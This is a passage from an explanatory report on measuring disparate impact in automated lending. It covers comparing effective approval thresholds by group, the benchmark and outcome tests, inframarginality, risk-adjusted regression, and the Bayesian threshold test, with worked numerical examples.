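# Measuring disparate impact in automated lending: estimating approval thresholds by group when repayment is seen only for approved loans

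## What does an audit compare when it compares approval thresholds?

Automated lending means deciding loan applications by computer, usually with a statistical model that uses an applicant's data to predict whether they will repay. The lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is high enough, and the approval threshold is the minimum probability required. A threshold audit estimates this minimum for different groups of applicants and compares the estimates. If a lender approves women only when they are at least 90% likely to repay, but approves men who are at least 83% likely, it holds women to a stricter standard, whether or not anyone intended it.

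In 1957, Gary Becker described discrimination as a double standard, in which a decision maker applies different thresholds to two groups. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) still defines it that way. An auditor could in principle look up an automated lender's threshold in its software, but that number can differ from the standard applicants actually face. Most of the work of an audit goes into estimating that standard.

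### From application to repayment

An applicant typically starts with an online form that asks for income, employment and the size of the loan. The lender adds a credit history and often much more. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of loans from a large US online platform, notes that such firms' risk models often rely on thousands of variables. The model uses these inputs to compute a score. Some scores are predicted probabilities of repayment, while others use their own scale, like the American FICO credit score, which goes from 300 to 850. The system approves applicants who score at or above a cut-off and refuses those below it. In its definition of a credit scoring system, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes the system as evaluating creditworthiness "mechanically".

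The lender then offers an approved applicant a loan amount, an interest rate and a repayment period. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so two approved applicants could face quite different prices. These terms also affect the risk of default, because a large monthly instalment is harder to pay than a small one. The probability of repayment therefore depends on the loan as well as the person. A repayment record begins only if the applicant accepts the offer, and months or years may pass before the lender knows whether the borrower has repaid or defaulted.

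Lenders differ in how much of this they automate. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, said in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated. European banks appear more cautious. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covers meetings between its supervisors and 13 banks. The banks described AI as a support for human credit decisions, except for small retail loans, which they sometimes automate. Their idea of a "human in the loop" varied, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to a customer who asked. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), who reported on the same meetings in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample to the whole sector.

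### What the auditor receives

An auditor works from a table with one row per application. The rows below are invented. The lender's score is the predicted probability of repayment, and the cut-off for approval is 0.85.

| Applicant | Sex | Age | Employment | Monthly income | Score | Decision | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 34 | Employee | 3,100 | 0.93 | Approved | Yes |
| 2 | M | 58 | Self-employed | 4,400 | 0.88 | Approved | No |
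| 3 | F | 27 | Self-employed | 2,600 | 0.84 | Refused | |
| 4 | M | 41 | Employee | 2,900 | 0.86 | Approved | Yes |
| 5 | F | 66 | Employee | 2,200 | 0.79 | Refused | |
| 6 | M | 45 | Employee | 3,500 | 0.91 | Approved, offer declined | |

Applicants 3 and 5 have no entry under "Repaid" because the lender refused them a loan, and applicant 6 has none because he turned down the offer. The blanks are not random, since every applicant the lender refused as too risky has one. Selective labels are outcomes that exist in the data only for the people a decision selected. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, list this problem among the ways data can make a credit score unfair, because the borrowers whose repayment a lender observes are not a random sample of applicants.

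Applicants 3 and 4 matter more to a threshold audit than the others because they are marginal applicants, whose decisions would have changed under a slightly more lenient or stricter rule. The lender would have approved applicant 3 with a cut-off of 0.84 and rejected applicant 4 with a cut-off of 0.87. Applicant 1 would have got her loan under either rule, so an auditor learns little from her row about where the threshold is.

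Real tables are rarely this complete. The platform gave Coots and colleagues two datasets that did not overlap. One held 79,251 loans from 2019 with their monthly repayments, and the other held 125,345 approved and refused applications from 2021 to 2023. The team had every variable in the lender's risk model, which is unusual, but the lender withheld the score itself, so they had to train their own model on the same inputs. The sex column was also an estimate. The platform inferred gender from first names because US lenders are not allowed to collect such information on their applicants.

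### The written cut-off and the standard a group faces

Gaebler and Goel give the threshold an exact form. Let $X$ stand for everything the lender knows about an applicant at the time of the decision, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The applicant's repayment probability is then

$$R = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

and the lender approves an applicant from group $g$ exactly when $R \ge t_g$. The number $t_g$ is the group's threshold. If $t_1$ is greater than $t_0$, members of group 1 need a better chance of repaying than members of group 0 before they get a loan. Actual decisions may be less clean than this, with approval becoming gradually more likely as $R$ rises, and Gaebler and Goel extend their analysis to cover that case.

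Much of the method comes from research on policing, where the group with the lower threshold is treated more harshly because people don't want to be searched. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, model a police officer who searches a driver when the probability that the driver carries contraband exceeds some threshold. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, describe stops of pedestrians in New York in the same terms. Loan applicants want to be approved, so in lending the group with the higher threshold is treated more harshly. If a paper instead expresses the threshold as a maximum risk of default, the lower threshold is the harsher one, since a lender that accepts at most a 10% risk of default requires at least a 90% probability of repayment.

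The definition above assumes that the lender knows $R$. What a lender actually has is a score $S$ from its model and a cut-off $c$ on that score, and the score may be wrong. An audit is therefore after what can be called the effective threshold, the true repayment probability of those members of a group who only just get approved. With one cut-off for everybody, the effective threshold is

$$t_g = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = c,\ G = g),$$

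where $G$ is the applicant's group. Take the invented lender again, with its cut-off of 0.85. Suppose that of 100 women who score exactly 0.85, 90 would repay, and that of 100 men with the same score, 83 would. The software contains a single number and treats every score alike, yet women face an effective threshold of 90% and men one of 83%. This happens when a score is miscalibrated, that is, when its predictions run too low or too high for one of the groups.

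The same real credit score can correspond to different repayment rates in different groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) simulates half a million applicants, 12% of them Black, using scores and repayment rates from FICO data. Each applicant's repayment probability in the simulation is the empirical rate for their group at their score. A single score cut-off can therefore require different repayment probabilities from different groups.

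The simulated lender in that work also has a separate cut-off for each group. This differs from an unintended gap in effective thresholds, because a lender may set separate cut-offs deliberately, either to favour a group or to remove a disparity. Hurlin and colleagues count group-specific thresholds among the known remedies for an unfair model, in which the lender adjusts the model's output after training to meet a chosen criterion of fairness. If women who score 0.79 and men who score 0.87 at the invented lender would both repay 86 times in 100, then cut-offs of 0.79 for women and 0.87 for men give both groups an effective threshold of 86%, though the law may not allow the lender to do this. This reverses the earlier situation, in which the same written cut-off held the two groups to different standards. An auditor who reads only the software would pass the lender with one cut-off and flag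 the lender with two. The auditor needs repayment data to tell which lender holds both groups to the same standard.

### Two things called latent

Statisticians call a quantity latent when the data don't record it directly. Papers on this subject use the word for two quantities that are easy to confuse.

The repayment probability behind each decision is latent, or unobserved, even for applicants who received loans. The table shows that Applicant 1 repaid, but not whether her chance of repaying was 70% or 98% when the lender approved her. Simoiu and colleagues treat both these probabilities and the thresholds as unobserved, and infer them from the pattern of decisions and results. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), which presents a later and much faster version of their method, calls it a "Bayesian latent variable model". In such a model, the analyst starts with stated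 assumptions about the unobserved quantities and uses the data to revise them.

The other is the outcome that a refused applicant would have had. This is a yes or no, and it is missing only for people who never took out the loan. The lender's records will never show whether Applicant 3 would have repaid. Lenders often fill such gaps with estimates, which is called reject inference. In the essay *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, Green, a data scientist who used to work on the subject at a US regulator, points out that these estimates inevitably introduce error into the outcome column. Green also thinks it is a mistake to drop the refused applicants, because those who remain are a very biased sample of all who applied.

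"Latent repayment variable" can mean either an applicant's unobserved repayment outcome or their probability of repaying, and estimating one does not supply the other. A lender could fill every blank under "Repaid" with a good guess and still not know the repayment probability of its marginal applicants. A model can also estimate the distribution of repayment probabilities in a group without predicting whether applicant 3 would repay.

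### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the adverse impact ratio

Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, such as sex, in the decision itself. A model that takes sex as an input and a cut-off that differs for women and men are both clear cases. Green adds that using a proxy for a protected characteristic could also raise the issue.

Disparate impact is the disadvantage that a neutral rule, one that doesn't mention a protected group, causes to that group without sufficient justification. The term comes from American law, where its standing in credit is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, removed this kind of liability from its equal-credit rules in April 2026, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* page records. This report mainly uses the term in its statistical sense, to mean a measurable inequality between groups under a neutral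 rule, here an inequality in effective thresholds. This sense leaves open whether the lender has a good justification and whether any statute forbids the practice.

The usual measure in industry is the much simpler adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a reference group's. If a lender approves 540 of 1,000 women and 720 of 1,000 men, the rates are 54% and 72%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. According to Green, many lenders treat a ratio below 80% or 90% as a sign of a possible problem, though there is no firm cutoff. Hurlin and colleagues trace the 80% figure to 1978 US employment guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes US rules on lending discrimination as closely tracking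 those on employment, with a looser test of whether one group receives a benefit at a "substantially higher rate".

The ratio is easy to compute because it uses only the group and decision columns of the auditor's table, but for the same reason it contains no information about repayment. A low value may reflect a stricter standard for women, or a difference in creditworthiness between the women and men who applied.

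### Why sex, age and employment type raise different questions

An auditor can run the same calculation on any column that divides applicants into groups, but the meaning of a gap between the groups' thresholds depends a good deal on the column.

Sex is a protected ground in most of the legal systems that this literature covers. The United States banned sex discrimination in credit in 1974, and the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) subchapter applies the ban to every aspect of a credit transaction. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) bars discrimination in the conditions for consumer credit on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex and age, but allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them. Worldwide, only about half of economies promote equal access to credit for women, according to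 the World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026).

Where the law protects sex, the lender normally leaves it out of the model, and the audit looks for differences that arise anyway. They can arise because other inputs carry some of the same information. In the loan data behind *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), women and men had almost identical rates on the outcome under study (0.931 and 0.932) and average credit scores about one point apart, but they differed in loan size, leverage and pricing. A model could partly infer an applicant's sex from inputs like these, even when sex is not an input.

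A lender may be using age openly in its credit decisions. American law protects age, but it makes an exception for credit scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets such a system use age as a predictor if applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well on that factor as younger ones. A lender may even score applicants in their twenties on a separate scorecard. Britain goes further and exempts financial services from its ban on age discrimination. Under the Equality Act schedule *Services and public functions* (2021), a lender that considers age in assessing risk must use relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. A higher threshold for some age group is therefore weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination than a higher threshold for women would be. An auditor also has to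 choose where to divide the age groups, and the American rule treats a gap between applicants aged 25 and 45 differently from one between applicants aged 45 and 65.

A lender can usually treat employment type as an ordinary input. The American statute does not list it among the protected grounds, and a creditor may consider how much an applicant earns and how likely the income is to continue. A self-employed applicant may look riskier than an employee on those measures, but the CFPB's rules forbid a creditor to discount income merely because it comes from part-time work. A lender can correct a mistake about the self-employed more easily than one about women, because it is free to give the model better information on how self-employed people repay.

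Employment type is legally relevant mostly because it may be a proxy for a protected trait such as sex or age. The CFPB's commentary gives the related example of length of employment, which may be short for a young applicant only because they have just entered the job market. If most of a lender's self-employed applicants are of one sex or age group, a higher effective threshold for the self-employed mostly affects that group, so the auditor has to check sex and age before attributing the gap to employment type alone.

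## Why do approval rates and repayment rates not settle the matter?

An auditor can use the lender's records to compare directly how often each group gets a loan and how often each group's borrowers repay. Researchers have built a test of discrimination on each comparison. Both tests can give the wrong answer even when the records are complete and accurate, because neither rate depends only on the approval threshold.

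### The benchmark test and the outcome test

The benchmark test compares approval rates across groups. Its simplest form is the adverse impact ratio. Most researchers also control for differences between applicants, usually with a regression, a statistical model that can estimate how much the chance of approval differs between women and men with, say, the same income and credit history. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of studies have used this approach, in fields from education to medicine.

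Comparing approval rates works best when the auditor can compare women and men who are equally likely to repay. If the lender still approves fewer of the women, the obvious explanation is that it holds them to a stricter standard. Automated lending comes closer to this than most settings because the lender's inputs are in a database, whereas a loan officer may have reacted to something in an interview that nobody wrote down. The test is much weaker without controls. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the 80% rule a crude test that will often flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. They add that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

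Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the results of decisions instead. He argued that even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, those who get loans should repay at the same rate as white borrowers, because a fair lender turns away the bad risks in both groups. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender has apparently approved only those who were exceptionally good risks. The test is attractive because the auditor needs only data on group, decision and repayment, and doesn't have to reconstruct or control for what else the lender knew about applicants.

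Becker's reasoning works if all the approved borrowers in a group have roughly the same chance of repaying, because the group's average is then close to the chance of its marginal borrower. In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd developed a model in which behaviour leads to this situation. Gaebler and Goel find the model interesting as theory but say critics consider its key assumption inconsistent with the evidence. In any case, loan applicants differ a great deal in how likely they are to repay.

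### One threshold, two wrong answers

A hypothetical lender knows exactly how likely each applicant is to repay and requires at least an 80% chance from everyone. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| Repayment probability | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 200 | Approved |
| 85% | 300 | 400 | Approved |
| 60% | 200 | 400 | Refused |

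The lender approves 800 applicants from group A (80%) and 600 from group B (60%). The adverse impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8 and so looks like bias against B.

Of A's 800 borrowers, 475 of those with a 95% chance of repaying and 255 of those with an 85% chance are expected to repay, so A's repayment rate is 730/800, or 91.3%. For B, the corresponding numbers are 190 and 340, so the rate is 530/600, or 88.3%. B's borrowers repay less often, which under the outcome test suggests that the lender is lenient towards B.

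The threshold is 80% for everyone, so both readings are wrong. The approval rates differ because 400 of B's applicants fall below the threshold, compared with 200 of A's. The repayment rates differ because about 63% of A's borrowers have a 95% chance of repaying, while only 33% of B's do. These safe borrowers raise A's average even though they are far above the threshold. The borrowers nearest the threshold have an 85% chance of repaying in both groups. An auditor who could identify them would see no difference between the groups, but the lender's records don't normally show which borrowers they are.

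Economists call safe borrowers, those well above the approval threshold, inframarginal. They create the problem of inframarginality for the outcome test, because average repayment among approved borrowers depends on the whole group's risk and not only on the threshold. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, two groups have different smooth distributions of repayment probability and share a threshold of 50%, but approved borrowers repay 71% of the time in one group and 64% in the other.

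The error can also go in the other direction. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender requires at least a 90% chance from everyone, black borrowers will repay more often than white borrowers, and the outcome test will wrongly indicate that the lender holds black applicants to a stricter standard. Jung and colleagues also cite police searches in North Carolina as a real case in which inframarginality probably made the test give the wrong result.

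### Too few controls, and too many

In the invented example, the benchmark test gives the right answer once the auditor controls for repayment probability, because the lender approves all applicants with a 95% or 85% chance of repaying and refuses all those with a 60% chance, regardless of group. A real auditor doesn't know each applicant's repayment probability and can only control for income, credit history and whatever else the data contain.

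Omitted-variable bias arises when the controls leave out something that affects the decision and also differs between the groups. Suppose a lender considers payment history, which differs between its female and male applicants. If the auditor's data lack that history, the regression's estimate for sex will include the effect of payment history, and the lender may appear to discriminate when it doesn't. Jung and colleagues regard this bias as the norm because analysts can rarely measure everything that went into a decision.

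Controlling for every available variable, which researchers call a kitchen-sink regression, can create the opposite problem, included-variable bias, in which a control absorbs the disparity that the auditor is trying to measure. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court established disparate impact. The company promoted only workers with a high-school diploma, which shut out most of its black employees although the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that compared black and white workers with the same schooling would have found little or no gap, because it would have controlled away the effect of the requirement that the Court found unlawful.

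*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a newer version of the work by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, turns the case into a small model. A worker without a diploma never gets promoted, and a worker with one gets promoted with a probability that depends only on experience. Black and white workers have the same experience on average but hold diplomas at different rates. Comparing workers with equal experience and schooling gives a racial gap of zero. But if 30% of black workers and 70% of white workers have diplomas, comparing them on experience alone gives promotion rates of 15% for black workers and 35% for white workers.

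Employment type can play the same role in a lending audit as the diploma. Suppose a lender approves 80% of full-time workers and 40% of part-time workers, and that 400 of its 1,000 female applicants work part time but only 100 of its 1,000 male applicants do. It then approves 64% of the women and 76% of the men. Within each employment type, women and men are approved at the same rate, so a regression that controls for employment type shows no gap. If part-time workers repay as well as full-time workers, this result is misleading, because the lender refuses many women for a reason unrelated to repayment.

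But if part-timers default more often, some of the gap reflects risk, and leaving out employment type would produce omitted-variable bias instead. The auditor needs to know how well employment type predicts repayment to decide whether it belongs in the regression. Ayres suggested a compromise: keep a doubtful control but cap its influence at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that such caps are hard to work out and defend in practice.

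### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which counts each variable only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In lending, this method would have three steps.

First, the auditor uses all available data to estimate each applicant's probability of repayment. The model includes sex and other protected characteristics where they improve the prediction, even if the lender is not allowed to use them. Leaving them out can distort the estimates. For example, models of reoffending that omit sex overstate the risk for women, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

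In the second step the auditor compares approval rates between groups and controls only for this estimate. With $D = 1$ for an approval and $\hat{R}$ for the estimated repayment probability, the regression is

$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid G, \hat{R}) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_G + h(\hat{R})\big),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability and $h$ is a flexible function of risk. The coefficient $\theta_G$ is zero for the reference group. If men are the reference group, a negative value for women means that the lender approves women less often than men with the same estimated risk. Because a lender with a cut-off goes abruptly from refusing to approving, Jung and colleagues recommend dividing risk into bins for such cases instead of assuming a straight-line relationship.

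The third step deals with omitted variables, which can still bias the estimate of risk. The auditor assumes an unrecorded factor of plausible strength and recalculates the disparity to see whether it remains. In the newer version, the auditor instead sets a single number, the average difference between true and estimated risk, and the method computes the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that number and the observed outcomes.

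Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were therefore about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. This ratio fell to 1.2 in a kitchen-sink regression, which controlled for things like "furtive movements" that officers recorded more often for some groups but that hardly predicted weapons. Controlling only for the estimated risk that the person carried a weapon raised the ratio to about 2. That finding would hold even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. It was less secure in precincts where nearly everyone stopped was non-white, because an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the risk estimates could have reversed it there.

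The first step is harder in a lending audit because the risk model is fitted to approved borrowers. A lender with a strict cut-off approves nobody below it, so the estimates for refused applicants are extrapolations. The risk-adjusted gap also depends on how many people a double standard affects, as well as on how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose the lender in the example raises B's threshold to 90% and leaves A's at 80%. The lender now treats the groups differently only among applicants with an 85% chance of repaying, approving all 300 from A and none of the 400 from B. These 700 people make up 35% of all applicants, so the average gap in approval at equal risk is 35 percentage points. With only 70 applicants in that band, the same thresholds would have produced a much smaller gap.

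An average can also hide gaps in opposite directions. In the New York data, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black pedestrians when risk was low, but less often when risk was high.

### Using both tests together

Gaebler and Goel propose a far simpler method, the robust outcome test. It indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's approved borrowers repay more often. If only one of these holds, the test is inconclusive. The auditor needs only each group's approval and repayment rates, with no controls or model of individual risk.

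The guarantee behind the test rests on one condition. Let $G = 1$ for the group that may face discrimination and $G = 0$ for the other, and let $R$ be the repayment probability as before. The condition is that

$$\Pr(G = 1 \mid R = r)$$

is monotonic in $r$, meaning that as one moves from the worst risks to the best, group 1's share of the applicants only ever falls or only ever rises. Statisticians know an equivalent condition as the monotone likelihood ratio property. Gaebler and Goel prove that if it holds, and if

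$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid G = 1) < \Pr(D = 1 \mid G = 0)$$

and

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, G = 1) > \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, G = 0),$$

then $t_1 > t_0$, so the lender holds group 1 to a higher threshold.

The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that group 1's threshold is no higher than group 0's, and shows that the two inequalities can't then both be true. Under the condition, one of the groups must be the better risk overall. If it is group 1, then at equal thresholds the lender approves group 1 at least as often as group 0, and lowering group 1's threshold can only add to its approvals, so its approval rate can't be the lower one. If group 1 is the worse risk, then at equal thresholds its approved borrowers repay no more often than group 0's, and lowering its threshold only lets in weaker borrowers, so its repayment rate can't be the higher one. Either way, one of the two signs of discrimination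 against group 1 is missing, so the auditor doesn't have to know which group is the better risk.

Gaebler and Goel summarise this by saying that at least one of the two tests must be correct. Both tests were wrong in the example, but the guarantee applies separately to each claim that a group faces a stricter standard. Only the benchmark test wrongly indicated a stricter standard for B, and only the outcome test wrongly indicated one for A. When the thresholds are equal, both tests can be wrong only if they contradict each other.

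The example meets the condition. B's share of the applicants is 67% among those with a 60% chance of repaying, 57% at 85% and 29% at 95%, so it falls all the way. (The simplest form of the theorem assumes smooth distributions, but the general version in Gaebler and Goel's supplement also covers a table with three levels of risk, as well as outcomes such as the lender's return.) The combined test then gives these results:

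| Thresholds | Approval, A and B | Repayment, A and B | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for both | 80% and 60% | 91.3% and 88.3% | Inconclusive |
| 80% for A, 90% for B | 80% and 20% | 91.3% and 95% | Stricter standard for B |

With a threshold of 90% for group B, only its 200 best applicants get loans. B's repayment rate rises above A's, and its approval rate falls further below A's. Both rates now correctly indicate that B faces a higher threshold than A.

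### How far the condition holds

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data from an online lending platform. They trained a model on about 260,000 borrowers whose repayment was known, then used it to estimate risk for 130,000 later applicants, including people who never received a loan. They sorted these applicants into ten bands of risk and looked at how the share of black applicants, relative to white ones, changed from band to band. They did the same for Hispanic applicants. The shares changed steadily enough that they concluded the condition holds approximately.

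Since real data never meet the condition perfectly, they also ran simulations. They applied many combinations of group thresholds to the estimated risks and checked the test results against those thresholds. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When they differed and the test reached a conclusion, it nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test was often wrong, and sometimes indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated lender favoured.

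This is encouraging for lending, but the evidence is about race, which the researchers had to infer from names and locations. They did not check the condition by sex, age or self-employment. The estimates for refused applicants are extrapolations here too, so an auditor can't fully verify the condition from the lender's records.

The condition is most likely to fail when one group's risk is much easier to judge than the other's. Gaebler and Goel construct an example in which the lender applies the same 50% repayment threshold to everyone. The lender approves 50% of the red group and 38% of the blue group, and 62% of the red borrowers repay compared with 67% of the blue. Both differences suggest discrimination against the blue group, even though the threshold is the same. They arise because the blue group's repayment probabilities are more spread out, so it has more clearly good and clearly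 bad applicants, while the red group is bunched in the middle. As repayment probability rises, the blue share of applicants therefore falls and then rises again instead of moving in one direction.

Something similar could happen with age if a lender has long credit histories for older applicants and almost none for younger ones. It can then tell good risks from bad among older applicants, but will give most younger applicants a middling probability. The robust test might then indicate a stricter standard for older applicants even if both groups face the same threshold. For risks that follow beta distributions, a common family of curves between 0 and 1, the condition holds exactly when the two groups' curves cross once, so an auditor who plots estimated risks and sees two crossings should distrust the result.

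Gaebler and Goel suggest that if the condition fails, that may itself be a reason for suspicion, because the lender could be ignoring information that would distinguish good applicants from bad in one group. Their example is redlining, in which American lenders disregarded individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. The repayment probability $R$ depends on which information the lender chooses to use, and comparing thresholds does not test that choice.

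### What an inconclusive result can hide

The test can also miss a stricter standard. In the example with A's threshold at 80%, if the lender refuses half of B's 400 applicants with an 85% chance of repaying but approves all of A's applicants with the same chance, B's approval rate drops to 40% and its repayment rate rises to 90%. That is still below A's 91.3%, so the test is inconclusive even though the lender treats B more harshly. The lender would have to refuse more than 280 of the 400 before B's repayment rate exceeded A's. Gaebler and Goel also found in simulations that the more the groups differ in underlying risk, the less often the test detects discrimination.

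Sampling error makes detection harder still. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing the differences in approval and repayment rates separately and using the larger p-value. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed. With B's threshold at 90%, the example has 200 borrowers from B and 800 from A. The evidence of a difference in approval rates is overwhelming, but the difference in repayment rates has a p-value of about 0.02. If each group had only 100 applicants, the same rates would give a p-value of roughly 0.26, far too high to support a finding. Defaults are rare among approved borrowers, so an auditor usually needs many loans to compare repayment rates with confidence.

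Even a clear result shows only which group faced the higher threshold. Any threshold for B above 85% and up to 95% would have produced the same 20% approval rate and 95% repayment rate. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger differences in the two rates go with more discrimination, but say that proving this would take further assumptions. Estimating the thresholds themselves requires assumptions about how repayment probabilities are distributed within each group, like those in the threshold test.

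## How does the threshold test estimate thresholds and repayment risk together?

The threshold test estimates both the approval threshold and the distribution of repayment probabilities for each group. This addresses inframarginality, because the model can attribute a high repayment rate to a large number of safe applicants instead of a strict lender. Simoiu and colleagues built the test for police searches and name lending as another possible use. The same equations apply to lending if approving a loan replaces searching a car and repayment replaces finding contraband.

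The auditor divides the applications by group and by a second feature, such as region or loan product. Each region or product is a unit, as each department is in the police data. For each group in each unit, the auditor counts the applications, approvals and repaid loans.

### The model and its two rates

The model describes what happens to an applicant from group $g$ in unit $d$ in three steps.

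1. The lender works out the applicant's repayment probability $p$. Across applicants, $p$ follows a beta distribution with mean $\phi_{gd}$ and concentration $\lambda_{gd}$.
2. The lender approves the loan if $p \ge t_{gd}$, where $t_{gd}$ is the threshold for that group in that unit.
3. An approved applicant repays with probability $p$.

The mean $\phi$ is the share of applicants who would repay if everybody got a loan. The concentration $\lambda$ describes how similar the applicants look to the lender. If it is high, most of them have a repayment probability near the mean. If it is low, many are close to 0 or 1, and the lender can easily tell good risks from bad. (In the textbook notation for beta distributions, $\alpha = \phi\lambda$ and $\beta = (1-\phi)\lambda$.)

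The auditor doesn't need to know the income or credit history behind any particular $p$. Whatever the lender knew about its applicants contributes to the spread of the curve, so a missing risk variable doesn't bias the test the way it biases a regression.

The approval rate is the share of the distribution at or above the threshold. With $F$ for the cumulative beta distribution, which gives the share below a point,

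$$a_{gd} = \Pr(p \ge t_{gd}) = 1 - F(t_{gd};\, \phi_{gd}, \lambda_{gd}).$$

The repayment rate is the average of $p$ among the approved. With $f$ for the beta density, and leaving out the subscripts,

$$q = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid p \ge t\,] = \frac{\int_t^1 p\, f(p)\, dp}{\int_t^1 f(p)\, dp}.$$

Multiplying a beta density by $p$ gives another beta density, with $\alpha$ larger by one, times the constant $\phi$. The top integral is therefore $\phi$ times the upper tail of that second curve, and

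$$q = \phi \cdot \frac{1 - F(t;\, \phi', \lambda + 1)}{1 - F(t;\, \phi, \lambda)}, \qquad \phi' = \frac{\phi\lambda + 1}{\lambda + 1}.$$

Suppose $\phi = 0.8$, $\lambda = 5$ and the threshold $t$ is 80%. Then $F(t) = t^4 = 0.41$, so the lender approves 59% of applicants. For the second curve, $F(t) = t^5 = 0.33$, so the repayment rate among approved applicants is $0.8 \times 0.67 / 0.59$, or about 91%.

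These two rates connect the model to the auditor's counts. If $n_{gd}$ people apply, $A_{gd}$ get approval and $B_{gd}$ repay, then

$$A_{gd} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{gd},\, a_{gd}), \qquad B_{gd} \sim \text{Binomial}(A_{gd},\, q_{gd}).$$

The likelihood is the product of these binomial probabilities over all groups and units, and it measures how well a set of thresholds and curves fits the records. This reduces millions of applications to two observed rates for each group and unit. In lending, some approved applicants turn the offer down, so the auditor has to replace $A_{gd}$ in the second formula with the number of loans taken up, and assume that applicants who accept are as likely to repay as those who decline would have been. That assumption could be wrong if applicants with few alternatives accept more often.

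### Why two rates cannot fix three unknowns

Each group in each unit has a mean, a concentration and a threshold, but the auditor observes only an approval rate and a repayment rate. Many combinations of these three parameters produce the same two rates.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of a group's applicants and 90% of those borrowers repay. The threshold could be 85%, with half the applicants having a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 70% chance. It could also be 60%, with a quarter of applicants having a 99% chance, another quarter an 81% chance and the remaining half a 30% chance. The lender would again approve half the group, and the approved applicants' chances would again average 90%. The approval and repayment rates are the same in both cases, although the first threshold is much stricter.

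Requiring a beta distribution rules out lumpy populations like these, but different thresholds can still produce the same approval and repayment rates. The curve in the earlier example, with a mean of 80%, a concentration of 5 and a threshold of 80%, gave an approval rate of 59% and a repayment rate of 91%. A curve with a mean of 84.6%, a concentration of 13 and a threshold of 84% gives the same two rates. If the first curve described men and the second women, the benchmark and outcome tests would both show no disparity, even though women faced a threshold four percentage points higher.

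Search rates and hit rates may not even show which group faces the lower threshold. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those, while they search 64% of blue drivers and find it on 44%. The red group's threshold is 30%. The blue group's rates fit equally well with a threshold of 35% if its risks are bunched together or 25% if they are more spread out.

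### Where the missing information comes from

The model gets around this by linking the curves of different groups and units:

$$\phi_{gd} = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\phi_g + \phi_d), \qquad \lambda_{gd} = \exp(\lambda_g + \lambda_d).$$

Every group and every unit has one effect on the mean and one on the concentration. The largest unit's effects are set to zero, and the other units' effects are measured relative to it. Because the first equation adds effects on the log-odds scale, the odds of repayment differ between two groups by the same factor in every unit. Suppose women's odds of repaying are 1.5 times men's. In a region where 80% of male applicants would repay, the odds are 4 to 1 for men and 6 to 1 for women, so about 86% of women would repay. In a region where 60% of men would repay, the same factor gives about 69% for women, and the model cannot represent a region where women are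 less likely to repay than men.

With $J$ groups and $K$ units, there are $2JK$ observed rates. The unknowns are $JK$ thresholds and $2(J + K - 1)$ risk parameters. The observed rates outnumber the unknowns when $(J-2)(K-2)$ is greater than 2, so three groups require at least five units.

| Groups | Units | Observed rates | Thresholds | Risk parameters | Rates minus unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
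| 2 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
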